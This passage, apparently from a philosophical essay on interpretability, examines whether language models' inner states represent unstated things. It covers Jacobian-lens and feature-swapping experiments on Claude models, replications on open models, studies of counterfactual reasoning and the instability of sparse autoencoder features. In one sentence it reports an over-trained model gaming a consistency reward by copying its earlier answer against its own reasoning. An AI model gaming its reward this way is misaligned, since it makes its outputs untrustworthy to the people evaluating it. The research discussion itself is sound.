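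Another experiment involves a date missing from the text. One of the model's features helps it add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it with the sum 36 + 59, but it is also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, the year of the volume. The citation omits the founding year, but the graph includes features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the addition feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model uses the same addition step for sums and citations. But the researchers changed the addition step, not the founding year, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the model uses the absent date.

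### The Jacobian lens

Lindsey and colleagues labelled features mainly by looking at the texts that activated them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues instead look at what an inner state would lead a model to write. This is meant to find states that the model is poised to put into words, even if it never does.

The Jacobian lens measures how a tiny change in each layer's activations would affect the score of every possible output token, at the same position and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives each token a direction in activation space, called its lens vector. The method is named after the Jacobian, a matrix of such effects.

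Suppose a layer has only two numbers. On average, raising the first by 0.01 raises the score of "spider" by 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. The lens vector for "spider" is then (3, −1). If the activation on some prompt is (2, 1), "spider" gets 3×2 − 1×1 = 5, ignoring a rescaling step. If the lens vector for "ant" is (1, 1), "ant" gets 3, so "spider" ranks higher on the list.

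Averaging over many texts keeps only the general tendency, since a state could make "spider" more likely in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that model, the lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and predict the next token in the last few. In the layers between, they often contain words that occur in neither the prompt nor the output.

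Researchers can also use the lens to change an activation. If it contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", they can swap the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged.

The lens is limited because each of its vectors belongs to a single token. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that a model might have one state for sheepdogs, or separate states for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. A list of single tokens wouldn't show such states clearly. A lens reading that contains "dog" and "man" therefore doesn't show whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog.

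### Oranges during a copying task

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", "orange" topped the list in several layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence correctly in both cases.

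The relevant words almost never appeared without any such instruction. They also appeared when the researchers told the model to ignore the topic, though less often than when they told it to think about the topic. In some cases, merely mentioning the topic had nearly as much effect as asking the model to focus on it, so some of these readings may only reflect what the prompt mentioned. This is less likely for "seven", which the model had to calculate.

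These readings are good evidence that the model has information about something the text doesn't mention. They don't show that the model uses it, since copying a sentence about a painting doesn't depend on oranges or on the answer to a sum. A list of words also can't show that a state is wrong. If the lens had shown "eight" instead of "seven", we could call this an error only if we already had reason to think the state was the model's result for the sum.

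### Spiders, ants and other silent steps

A question with an unstated intermediate step is a better test of whether the model uses such a state. Neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, "8", contains the word "spider". Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to find "spider" in the middle layers, and when they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed to "6". They also repeated the rhyme experiment with a different poem. The model was going to end a line with "the coming fight", but after they replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

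They then tried 50 factual questions of this kind, replacing each intermediate step with a random alternative of the same type. They counted a trial as a success if the answer that fitted the new step became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The lens vector for "spider" might also contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the exchange could just put in a new answer. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged either the intermediate steps or the answers themselves at different layers. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate steps took effect about 17 per cent earlier than exchanging the answers. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

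The researchers also looked for the intermediate steps without using the lens. For each step, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same thing with different clues and asked different questions about it. They then split this average into a part that a few lens vectors could account for and a remainder. The first part made up about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they stopped the change from spreading to the lens vectors for the same thing. So the lens seems to pick out the part of the state that matters most for the answer.

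Some calculations have more than one unwritten step. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 answers correctly with 49, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed by activation patching that each number affected the calculation in the same layers where the lens showed it.

Taken one question at a time, these experiments meet the condition of use well. They meet the condition of error in the same limited way as the Dallas experiment. A state that stands for an ant doesn't fit an animal that spins webs, and we can judge "6" wrong by what the question asks. But the researchers inserted that state. We would have better evidence that the model had misrepresented the animal if it gave a wrong answer without intervention and the lens showed a wrong intermediate step that would explain it.

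### One state for several questions

If a state is about France, it should help the model answer more than one question about France. Gurnee and colleagues made the same change, replacing "France" with "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model also named the yuan when asked about the currency.

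These are selected examples. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The exchange produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials (about 40 per cent), and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, and it worked better when the original word had been strongly present beforehand. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the research, sensibly describes the result as meaningful evidence that the model reuses the state, but not that the state fully controls the answer.

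Anthropic argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the change would have affected at most one answer, but this doesn't seem to follow. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the lens vector for "France" by averaging over many different texts. If the model had one state for French geography and another for the French language, and both made the word "France" more likely, the average would include part of each, so swapping that vector for another could change both states at once. Butlin and colleagues make a related point about the finding that lens vectors affect unusually many of the model's components. They would expect the lens to find states with large effects, even if those states produced their effects in different ways.

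Another drawback of France as a test case here is that all of these prompts contain the word "France". The experiment shows something about how the model reuses a state for a thing the prompt mentions, but it doesn't test states for things the prompt doesn't mention.

Another experiment used Spanish passages that did not name their language. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state, the model's answer for the passage's language became French. Its answer for a famous author who wrote in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, these answers changed on essentially every trial.

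The same exchange had almost no effect when the task was to continue the passage. The model kept writing in Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. It must therefore also carry information about the language in some other form, so a word's absence from the lens's list doesn't show that the model lacks the information. The state the lens finds is about Spanish, if it is about anything, but the model uses it only for some purposes.

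This is a better example than France of one state serving several purposes. Still, Spanish is absent only in the sense that the passage doesn't name it. Every word of the passage is Spanish, so the language is much closer to being in plain view than a spider or Texas is.

Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard this reuse as one of the main similarities between the model and their theory of the human brain. Most of their commentary is about consciousness, but some of their points matter for content regardless of one's view on consciousness. For instance, they note that lens readings tend to be "spiky", with a few words far ahead of all the others, as they would expect of a system that works with continuous quantities but imitates discrete symbols. That would fit the idea that the model has separate parts to combine, although it doesn't show that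 it binds them together.

They also think the number of active lens vectors overstates how much the model represents. About 25 are usually active at once, but many overlap in meaning, and later analyses suggested about six coherent ideas in total. After the model reads the word "shark", for example, the list of active vectors includes "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The word at the top of such a list is therefore at best an approximate label. The model may have a state about some sea creature, but it may be unclear whether that state is about sharks in particular.

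### Taking the states away

Gurnee and colleagues also removed these states without replacing them. At every position, over a range of layers, they took out the ten most active lens vectors. They kept the vector for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just be preventing the model from writing its answer.

When they did this over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 failed almost all of the questions with a silent intermediate step. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a passage. It did much worse on translation, summaries and writing sonnets, so the damage wasn't limited to step-by-step reasoning.

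On school maths problems, removing the inner states did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer straight away. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps partly replaced the inner states. We would expect this if those states held information missing from the text, since once the model has written "21" it can read the number instead of keeping it in a hidden state.

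The removal experiment shows that states of this kind matter for questions about unmentioned things, but it can't show what any one of them is about. Removing ten vectors at every position is too coarse for that, and the model's worse performance is consistent with many different accounts of their content.

### Other models

Independent researchers have tried some of this on models that anyone can download. *J-Space* describes a small test on Google's Gemma-3-4b with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. With a simpler method, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. The test read the representation but did not swap it for another, so it is evidence that the model held the information but does not show that the model used it.

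Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models. He and two junior colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short texts. He says they replicated the core claims, and some individual results held up. For example, telling the model to hold something in mind had a moderate effect on the readings. But the rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed. He thinks this could be due to mistakes by the experimenters or to the weaker model.

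The most important questions here are those with an unstated intermediate step. Swapping that step had some effect on Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda's explanation is that in a prompt such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", champagne could activate a general "Frenchness" while "capital" activates something all capitals share. Together these could give "Paris" without the model identifying France and then looking up its capital. Swapping France for another country would then change the answer only because "France" and "Paris" share the same Frenchness.

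If that is how Qwen answers, it may have no separate state about the country. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 because, in the layers where the intermediate step should matter, swapping that step works better than swapping the answer. That seems right, but the evidence for separate intermediate states is then much stronger in Anthropic's models than in Qwen. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris.

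### Only a readiness to say "Texas"

The Jacobian lens finds states by their tendency to make a model write certain words. A sceptic could therefore say that the "spider" and "Texas" states are only tendencies to write those words, and that nothing in the model is about an animal or a place.

A state that makes the word "Texas" more likely may still represent Texas, since a person who is thinking about Texas is usually ready to say "Texas" too. The sceptic has to claim that the state is only this readiness, and then explain how it leads to "Austin". One possible explanation is that the later layers learned from text in which the words "Texas" and "capital" come before "Austin", so they might respond to a strong tendency to write "Texas" much as they would to the written word.

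An experiment inspired by a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache found an inner state that seems to help a model avoid writing a word, whereas a readiness to write the word should make the model more likely to write it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it. They told the model either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed the "France" vector from the later of the layers they studied, the model became less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as the sceptic would predict. When they removed it from the earlier layers, the model could still name France when told to, but its failures to avoid naming France increased about fivefold, so the early state helps the model avoid saying "France" when told to name a different country.

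This is the most convincing evidence against treating every such state as a readiness to speak. It also suggests that the sceptic may be right about some layers and wrong about others. But the early state could still be about the word "France" rather than the country. Someone can avoid saying "France" without knowing anything about the country, as long as they know which word to avoid.

Lindsey and colleagues give a simpler example, the calculation "(4 + 5) * 3 ==". The features for "4 + 5" push the model towards writing "9". When the context shows that there is more to calculate, they also activate features that use 9 as a step towards 27.

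In a further test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and when they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model wrote the Chinese word for "long". A readiness to write an English word wouldn't by itself explain why the Chinese answer changed. However, Nanda suspects that words with the same meaning in the two languages have similar vectors, in which case the swap may have changed the Chinese word directly.

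Using one state for several purposes counts against the sceptic only if the purposes are different enough. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of the number of characters in a line. It answered "F" for a number in the forties, and "S" after they replaced the forties with the sixties. The model never wrote the number, but a readiness to write "sixty" would be enough to produce this answer, because the first letter belongs to the word. The number of a spider's legs is different because the word "spider" has six letters and the animal has eight legs, so a state that leads to "8" must be connected with something people say about the animal and not just with the spelling of its name.

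The connection could still come entirely from text, where "spider" and "eight legs" often occur together. None of these exchanges separates the facts about spiders from what people usually write about them, so the state could be about the animal or about a pattern in how the word is used. But the exchanges do make it hard to argue that the state is only a readiness to write one word.

For Texas, the evidence that would best separate the two readings is a single state that leads to the right answers to several unrelated questions, on prompts that never name Texas. Existing experiments come close, but none provides it. The Texas and spider exchanges involve things the prompt doesn't mention, but each tests only one kind of question. The France exchange covers several questions, but the prompt names France. The 90 prompts come closest, because the researchers had averaged each state over different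 questions about something unmentioned. But the 61 per cent figure is a total for all the prompts, so it doesn't show how often the answers to several questions about the same thing changed together.

A direct test would take the "California" inner state from a question about the capital of the state containing Oakland and put it into other questions about the state containing Dallas. If the model's answer for the largest city changed from Houston to Los Angeles, and its answer for a neighbouring state changed from Oklahoma to Oregon, the inner state would be doing much more than selecting a capital. Researchers could also tell the model to answer without naming the state that contains the city. The model would then need to suppress any readiness to write "California", but information about California would still be useful for the answer.

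## Counterfactual suppositions inside language models

A model might be given the prompt "Suppose Dallas were in California. What would be the capital of its state?" The right answer is Sacramento. In the original Dallas experiment, researchers got this answer by replacing the model's "Texas" features with "California" ones. Here the prompt describes the change, and any change to the features is left to the model. A model that answers "Sacramento" may or may not have an inner state with counterfactual content, depending on how it reached the answer.

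### Three ways to reach "Sacramento"

The model could produce "Sacramento" mostly by copying. Attention would carry "California" from the first sentence to the end of the prompt, where later layers would combine it with "capital" to get the answer. This process would not involve Dallas, so no internal state would need to represent where Dallas is.

Another possibility is that the prompt overwrites the stored fact. The weights normally lead the activations at "Dallas" to carry information about Texas. The prompt's first sentence might make those activations carry information about California instead. Such a state could represent that Dallas *is* in California, which would be a false representation of the actual world, like the edited board in the Othello experiments.

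The model could instead represent Dallas both as actually in Texas and as in California under the supposition, with something in the activations to keep track of which is which. Only this would amount to representing a counterfactual, because a supposition has to stay separate from beliefs about the same thing. Replacing Texas with California in the activations isn't enough, even though Texas is still in the weights and the model will answer "Austin" the next time someone asks. Similarly, a person who believes whatever she last heard and forgets it by morning isn't supposing that Dallas is in California when she hears it, because she believes it.

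Other questions after the same first sentence would help to tell these patterns apart:

| Question after "Suppose Dallas were in California" | Copying | Overwriting | Holding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would be the capital of its state? | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| What is the capital of the state Miami is in? | Sacramento | Tallahassee | Tallahassee |
| Which state is Dallas really in? | California | California | Texas |

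Even "Texas" in the last row isn't conclusive, because the word "really" might lead the model to ignore the first sentence. A better question would require both locations, such as "Would the capital of its state be further north than it really is?" Sacramento is north of Austin, so the answer is yes. Researchers could change one inner state at a time. If they replaced the inner state for "California" with one for "Hawaii", the answer should become "no", because Honolulu is south of Austin. If they replaced the one for "Texas" instead, the answer should stay "yes", because Sacramento is north of Honolulu. A model that passed this test would be using one inner state as the supposed location and the other as the actual one. Existing experiments test this less directly.

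### An iPhone developed by Google

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96 per cent of cases, the model assigned a higher probability to the word from the false statement than to the true answer.

They traced the two words through the model with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last. In the early layers, they found the true answer mainly at the position of the subject, "iPhone", and the false one at the position of "Google". Attention then moved both to the end of the prompt, and the false answer began to score higher after the fifth of the model's 12 layers. Attention consists of many units, called heads, each of which draws on other tokens in its own way. The most active heads all drew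 on the word "Google". Those that favoured "Apple" did so by lowering the score for "Google", not by raising the score for "Apple".

The scores for the true and false words both rise through the layers, to around 15 at the end. Multiplying by five the attention that two of the heads paid to the false word raised the share of true answers from 4 to 50 per cent. Both results count against the true answer being completely overwritten. But a model can hold two candidates for the next word without holding one as a fact and the other as a supposition. "Google" has the higher score, and nothing in these results marks it as supposed.

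*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia 6.9B and confirmed most of the findings. It also found that the prompts did not all concern facts that the model got right when nothing contradicted them, as they were supposed to. GPT-2 small met this requirement on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Many prompts also asked who made a product whose name contained the true answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". This may be why the true answer seemed to be stored at the position of the subject.

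After filtering the prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone?" The share of true answers from GPT-2 small rose from 5 to 50 per cent. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, but that is a large difference for a change of wording. If the model had been applying the redefinition, it should have produced "Google" either way. The instruction at the start mattered much less. Replacing "Redefine" with words such as "Validate" or "Fact Check" left the share of true answers between 2 and 6 per cent. GPT-2 small seems to have been mostly copying the sentence from earlier in the prompt.

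The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta, were less clear. The two answers competed there too, but adjusting the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. The newer model may spread the computation over more heads, or the logit lens may miss the heads that matter. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* also repeated the original work and confirmed that in GPT-2 the competition takes place mainly in later layers and depends on a small set of heads.

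### The Eiffel Tower in Italy

The iPhone prompts contain the word that counts as the counterfactual answer, whereas the Dallas prompt doesn't contain "Sacramento". Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied questions that combine a supposition with stored knowledge. One asks which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but still use its knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In the Dallas prompt, the supposition supplies the step from Dallas to California, and the model has to use stored knowledge to get from California to Sacramento.

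Researchers tested commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking), which reasons at length before it answers, on yes-or-no questions about causes. For example, they told a model to assume that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. When the assumption agreed with the model's existing knowledge, accuracy was between 90 and 100 per cent. When it added something new, such as that rain causes a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60 and 75 per cent without further training. When it contradicted the model's existing knowledge, accuracy was close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

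I would be wary of reading too much into that last figure.

The prompts ask whether one event "logically" causes another and invite the model to extrapolate beyond the context. A careful person might well answer "no" to the question about cacti, since too much water would still harm a cactus even if rain expanded deserts. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a disagreement about what the question means. Yamin and colleagues also suspect that commercial models rely on stored facts because companies train them to be factual. In that case, a model might represent the supposition and still not use it in its answer.

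To avoid the effects of such training, the researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an invented set of facts. Each fact linked one entity to another, and after long training the networks could combine two links in ways they hadn't seen before. The researchers then trained them further on questions that included a supposition. The supposition changed the first link in a third of the questions, changed the second link in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest, like supposing that New York is in Canada when the question is about the Eiffel Tower.

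The networks soon learned to repeat the entity named in the supposition. This gives the right answer whenever the supposition changes the second link, as it does when Paris moves to Italy. But they never did well when the supposition was irrelevant, as in the Miami question in the table, and they failed in the way expected if they were copying.

When training included suppositions from the start, accuracy approached 100 per cent even on the hardest of the three kinds of question, and the networks learned faster if a special token marked the suppositions. So the earlier failures came from how the networks were trained, not from a limit on what a transformer can do.

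This success rules out simple copying but not overwriting. A network that changed one link for the length of a prompt would get all three kinds of question right, because none of them involves both the supposed link and the actual one. The special token is a little like the quotation marks in Leslie's account of pretence, but the researchers put it in the input and didn't examine its effect on the activations. They also warn that training on suppositions can make a model worse at ordinary factual questions. One possible reason is that the suppositions alter its stored facts, which Leslie's quotation marks were supposed to prevent.

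### Changing one thing about an actual case

Many counterfactual questions depend on the details of what actually happened. The 2025 paper *Counterfactual reasoning* gives the example of John, who is in bed with flu that he caught at a party. If he hadn't gone, he would now be visiting his grandmother. To study this kind of reasoning precisely, the researchers trained networks on pairs of numbers that follow the rule

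y = βx + u

Here β is the same for every pair in a prompt, and u is a random disturbance that differs from pair to pair. Suppose β is 2 and one pair is x = 3, y = 7. The disturbance for that pair is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The prompt gives the network several pairs, indicates which one the question is about and supplies the new x, but it doesn't state β or u.

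A transformer modelled on GPT-2 came close to the lowest possible error when given enough pairs. Older types of network could also do the task, but the transformer learned more from a few pairs. Without attention, it did not improve when the prompt contained more pairs. Networks did better with more layers, for the same number of attention heads, and with more varied training data.

This task requires the network to use both the actual and the supposed value of the same thing. A network that replaced the 3 with the 5 and kept no trace of the 3 couldn't work out the answer. The task is therefore better evidence against overwriting than the questions about Paris.

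However, the paper also proves that problems of this kind reduce to a transformation of the numbers in the prompt. In the example, the network could copy the 7 and add 2 × (5 − 3), so it wouldn't need a separate state for the disturbance or for an imagined situation. The prompt also largely separates the actual and supposed values, since they appear in different places. In the Dallas prompt, Texas has to come from the weights, so the model would have to keep it separate from California without that help.

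### Undoing a supposition

A model that keeps the facts separate from a supposition should be able to return to the facts when the supposition ends. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) base a test on this idea in *Better Think Thrice* and call it double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes something in the question and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers match.

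In one example, Microsoft's Phi-4 calculated that 25 of the 40 televisions a shop had sold were OLED. It then recalculated on the supposition that five more of the 40 were smart TVs, and got 20. When it undid this change, it got 25 again. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B failed on a question about how much sunscreen Pamela should pack. It first answered four bottles, then two on the supposition that she used it half as often. To undo the change, it restored her original rate of use but also doubled the size of the bottles, so it got two again. Its arithmetic was right each time, but it hadn't returned to the original situation. When the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt, Qwen3 8B reasoned at greater length, corrected a mistake in undoing the change and answered four.

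Lin and colleagues tested six open models of this kind, including Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the models were accurate more often than they were consistent on school maths problems, but on questions about short computer programs the models were generally consistent more often than they were accurate. Lin and colleagues think the models had memorised many of the maths answers, which would help them answer the original question but not change it and change it back.

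The test compares only the first and third answers, so a model that ignored both changes would pass every time. A model could also pass by copying its first answer, which is still in the text when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues saw this copying when they deliberately trained Llama 3.2 3B for too long with consistency as the reward. The model's reasoning in the third step pointed to a different answer, but it repeated the first one anyway. They suggest running the steps separately when this matters, so that the model can't see its first answer.

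The test would reveal more about inner states if the supposition contradicted a stored fact. Researchers could tell the model to suppose that Dallas is in California, ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then tell it to drop the supposition and ask again. If the answers were "Sacramento" and then "Austin", the model couldn't have ignored the supposition or copied "Austin" from the text. But it might still have replaced Texas with California in its activations and later retrieved Texas from its weights, so researchers would also have to check whether the activations represented Texas while the supposition applied.

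### False, impossible or only supposed

A model needs some internal difference between a supposition and the facts to keep them apart. A state that marks "Dallas is in California" as false might provide part of that difference. Researchers can often tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, though not always with a single direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in small models, a single direction fell further behind a full probe as the share of facts the model couldn't produce grew.

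Some suppositions are impossible as well as false. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, studied Google's Gemma 3 4B using 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases, including a square that is also a circle and the sentence "This sentence is false". The prompts also included a coherent counterpart for each case. At layer 18 of 34, a probe could tell the coherent prompts from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). Controls that used only the length or wording of the prompts reached at most 0.54. The probe was tested on cases it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising a reworded version of a familiar one.

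Lee didn't compare impossible statements with ones that are false but possible, so the result doesn't show whether the model treats an impossible statement as just a very false one. The difference matters for suppositions because a false statement such as "Dallas is in California" could have been true, while an impossible one such as "a square is a circle" could not.

Lee does not conclude that the model has a concept of impossibility, because the probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. Lee would also want to see the same pattern in other models and under new systems of rules. All the coherent prompts were controls, so the probe may have detected something else that the controls had in common.

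Even a well-established direction for falsehood wouldn't be a direction for supposition, because people can recognise that a claim is false without supposing it, and can suppose something that turns out to be true. Such a direction could still help researchers study the Dallas prompt. If the model represented "Dallas is in California" as false while using it to reach "Sacramento", overwriting would be a poor explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out copying, for example with the question about Miami.

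### Wrong answers and missing states

Gemma chose the right label for only 55 per cent of the prompts, and it called 58 of the 85 prompts paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions. Its balanced accuracy at judging whether a prompt was coherent was 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the probe, so the activations seem to have contained information that the model didn't use well in its answers. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports something similar for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model's activations represented whether a question had an answer, but this was separate from its tendency to decline to answer.

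A wrong answer to a counterfactual question is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the supposition. GPT-5's poor results on contradictory assumptions could mean that it didn't represent them, that it did but answered from the stored fact, or that it interpreted the question differently. The errors of the small networks that repeated an irrelevant supposition are more informative because they followed a pattern. But even these networks might have represented the supposition correctly and only misjudged when it was relevant.

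The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Companies have released much stronger models since, and these results don't show whether those models still fail. The researchers who studied the internals of pretrained models used small ones, such as GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, while Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 only by its answers. A stronger model might be more likely to represent a fact and a supposition at the same time, but testing this would require access to its activations on prompts like the one about Dallas.

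## Whether the parts found by analysis are the model's own

To find out whether a model keeps a supposition about Dallas apart from the facts, researchers first have to divide its activations into parts. An activation is a long list of numbers, and endlessly many sums of vectors give the same list, just as 5 + 7 and 10 + 2 both give 12. Nobody can tell from the total alone which parts were added to get it. If a particular sum reflects the method of analysis and not the model, we may learn nothing from its "Texas" part about how the model works.

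The combinatorial theory explains a state's content by the contents of the smaller states that the system combines. If a model's activations have no such parts, the theory doesn't apply to them, even if the researchers' labels fit together well. An activation as a whole might still have content because of its causal role, but that content would need a different explanation.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

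Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard equations for a sparse autoencoder. For an activation h, they are

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation into a list, z, of how active each feature is. The second is the decoder, which uses z to rebuild the activation. W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the numbers in z to zero.

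Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, assume the encoder and decoder use the same directions and the constants are zero.

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction. A gets 3, B gets 4, and C gets 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.
2. In a common version called TopK, σ keeps only the highest scores. If it keeps one, C stays at 5 and the others become zero.
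3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its direction and adds the results. Here that gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly the original activation.

The weights start out random. During training, the autoencoder processes a huge number of activations, and small adjustments to the weights reduce the total of

‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z)

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activation. R(z) is a penalty that grows with feature activity, and α sets its weight. TopK doesn't need the penalty, because it limits the number of active features directly.

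But 3A + 4B is also exactly (3, 4), so nothing about this activation favours C over A and B together. The autoencoder uses C because the method is designed to keep few features active, and C does alone what would otherwise take both A and B. If A meant gold and B meant a mountain, the autoencoder would describe the activation with a single golden-mountain feature, even if the model had produced the activation by adding A and B.

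This makes it harder to test the combinatorial theory with autoencoders. A model that combined 50 states with 10 kinds of question would need only 60 parts, but a large autoencoder has room for a separate feature for each of the 500 combinations, such as Texas's capital or Texas's governor. Because autoencoders are trained to keep few features active, they can represent a combination that is common enough in the training data as a single feature, which hides the fact that it is a combination.

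### Different runs and different sizes

If an autoencoder finds features that are already in the model, training it again from a different random start, or seed, should produce much the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two received the same data in the same order and differed only in their seed.

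Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this test, 42 per cent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

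Many of the unmatched features still had good labels. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the label predicted the feature's activity well. The closest feature in the other run responded to fragments of words. A label that fits is therefore poor evidence that a feature belongs to the model, because another run could have produced different features with labels that fit just as well.

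How many features match across seeds depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders with a penalty instead of TopK, had found that more than 90 per cent matched. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap when they used the penalty or trained for longer, but less when the autoencoder had more features. The last result is discouraging because researchers had hoped that bigger autoencoders would get closer to the model's true features.

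Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a match in the other 95. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of them, though most features appeared in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none. The higher average is consistent with the 30 per cent for Llama, since GPT-2 is a much smaller model and its autoencoders had far fewer features.

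The unstable features mostly responded to superficial details such as punctuation and fragments of words, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. When Gerasimov and colleagues rebuilt the activations without some of the stable features, the model's predictions got clearly worse. Leaving out four times as many unstable features had much less effect.

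The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Instead of A and B, an autoencoder could use C and D = (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to C. Either pair can describe every point on the plane, so two runs may find the same plane but share no directions in it. When Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data whose true features they had chosen themselves, the autoencoders likewise recovered the right region but not the features.

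In such cases the model's own part may be the whole plane, and it may be a mistake to ask which direction in it is the real feature. The combinatorial theory is compatible with this, because it doesn't require a part to be a single direction. But a researcher who pushed an activation along one direction in the plane, and called that direction "Texas", could be changing only part of the relevant state.

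Another problem is that the features found depend on the size of the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares autoencoders of different sizes and finds that larger ones contain some features similar to those in smaller ones and some that the smaller ones lack. It also describes training autoencoders on the features of another autoencoder, which divides those features into further interpretable parts. A feature for Texas might divide into one for US states, one for the South and one for oil. The paper concludes that the choice of size is subjective and leaves open whether there is any correct set of units.

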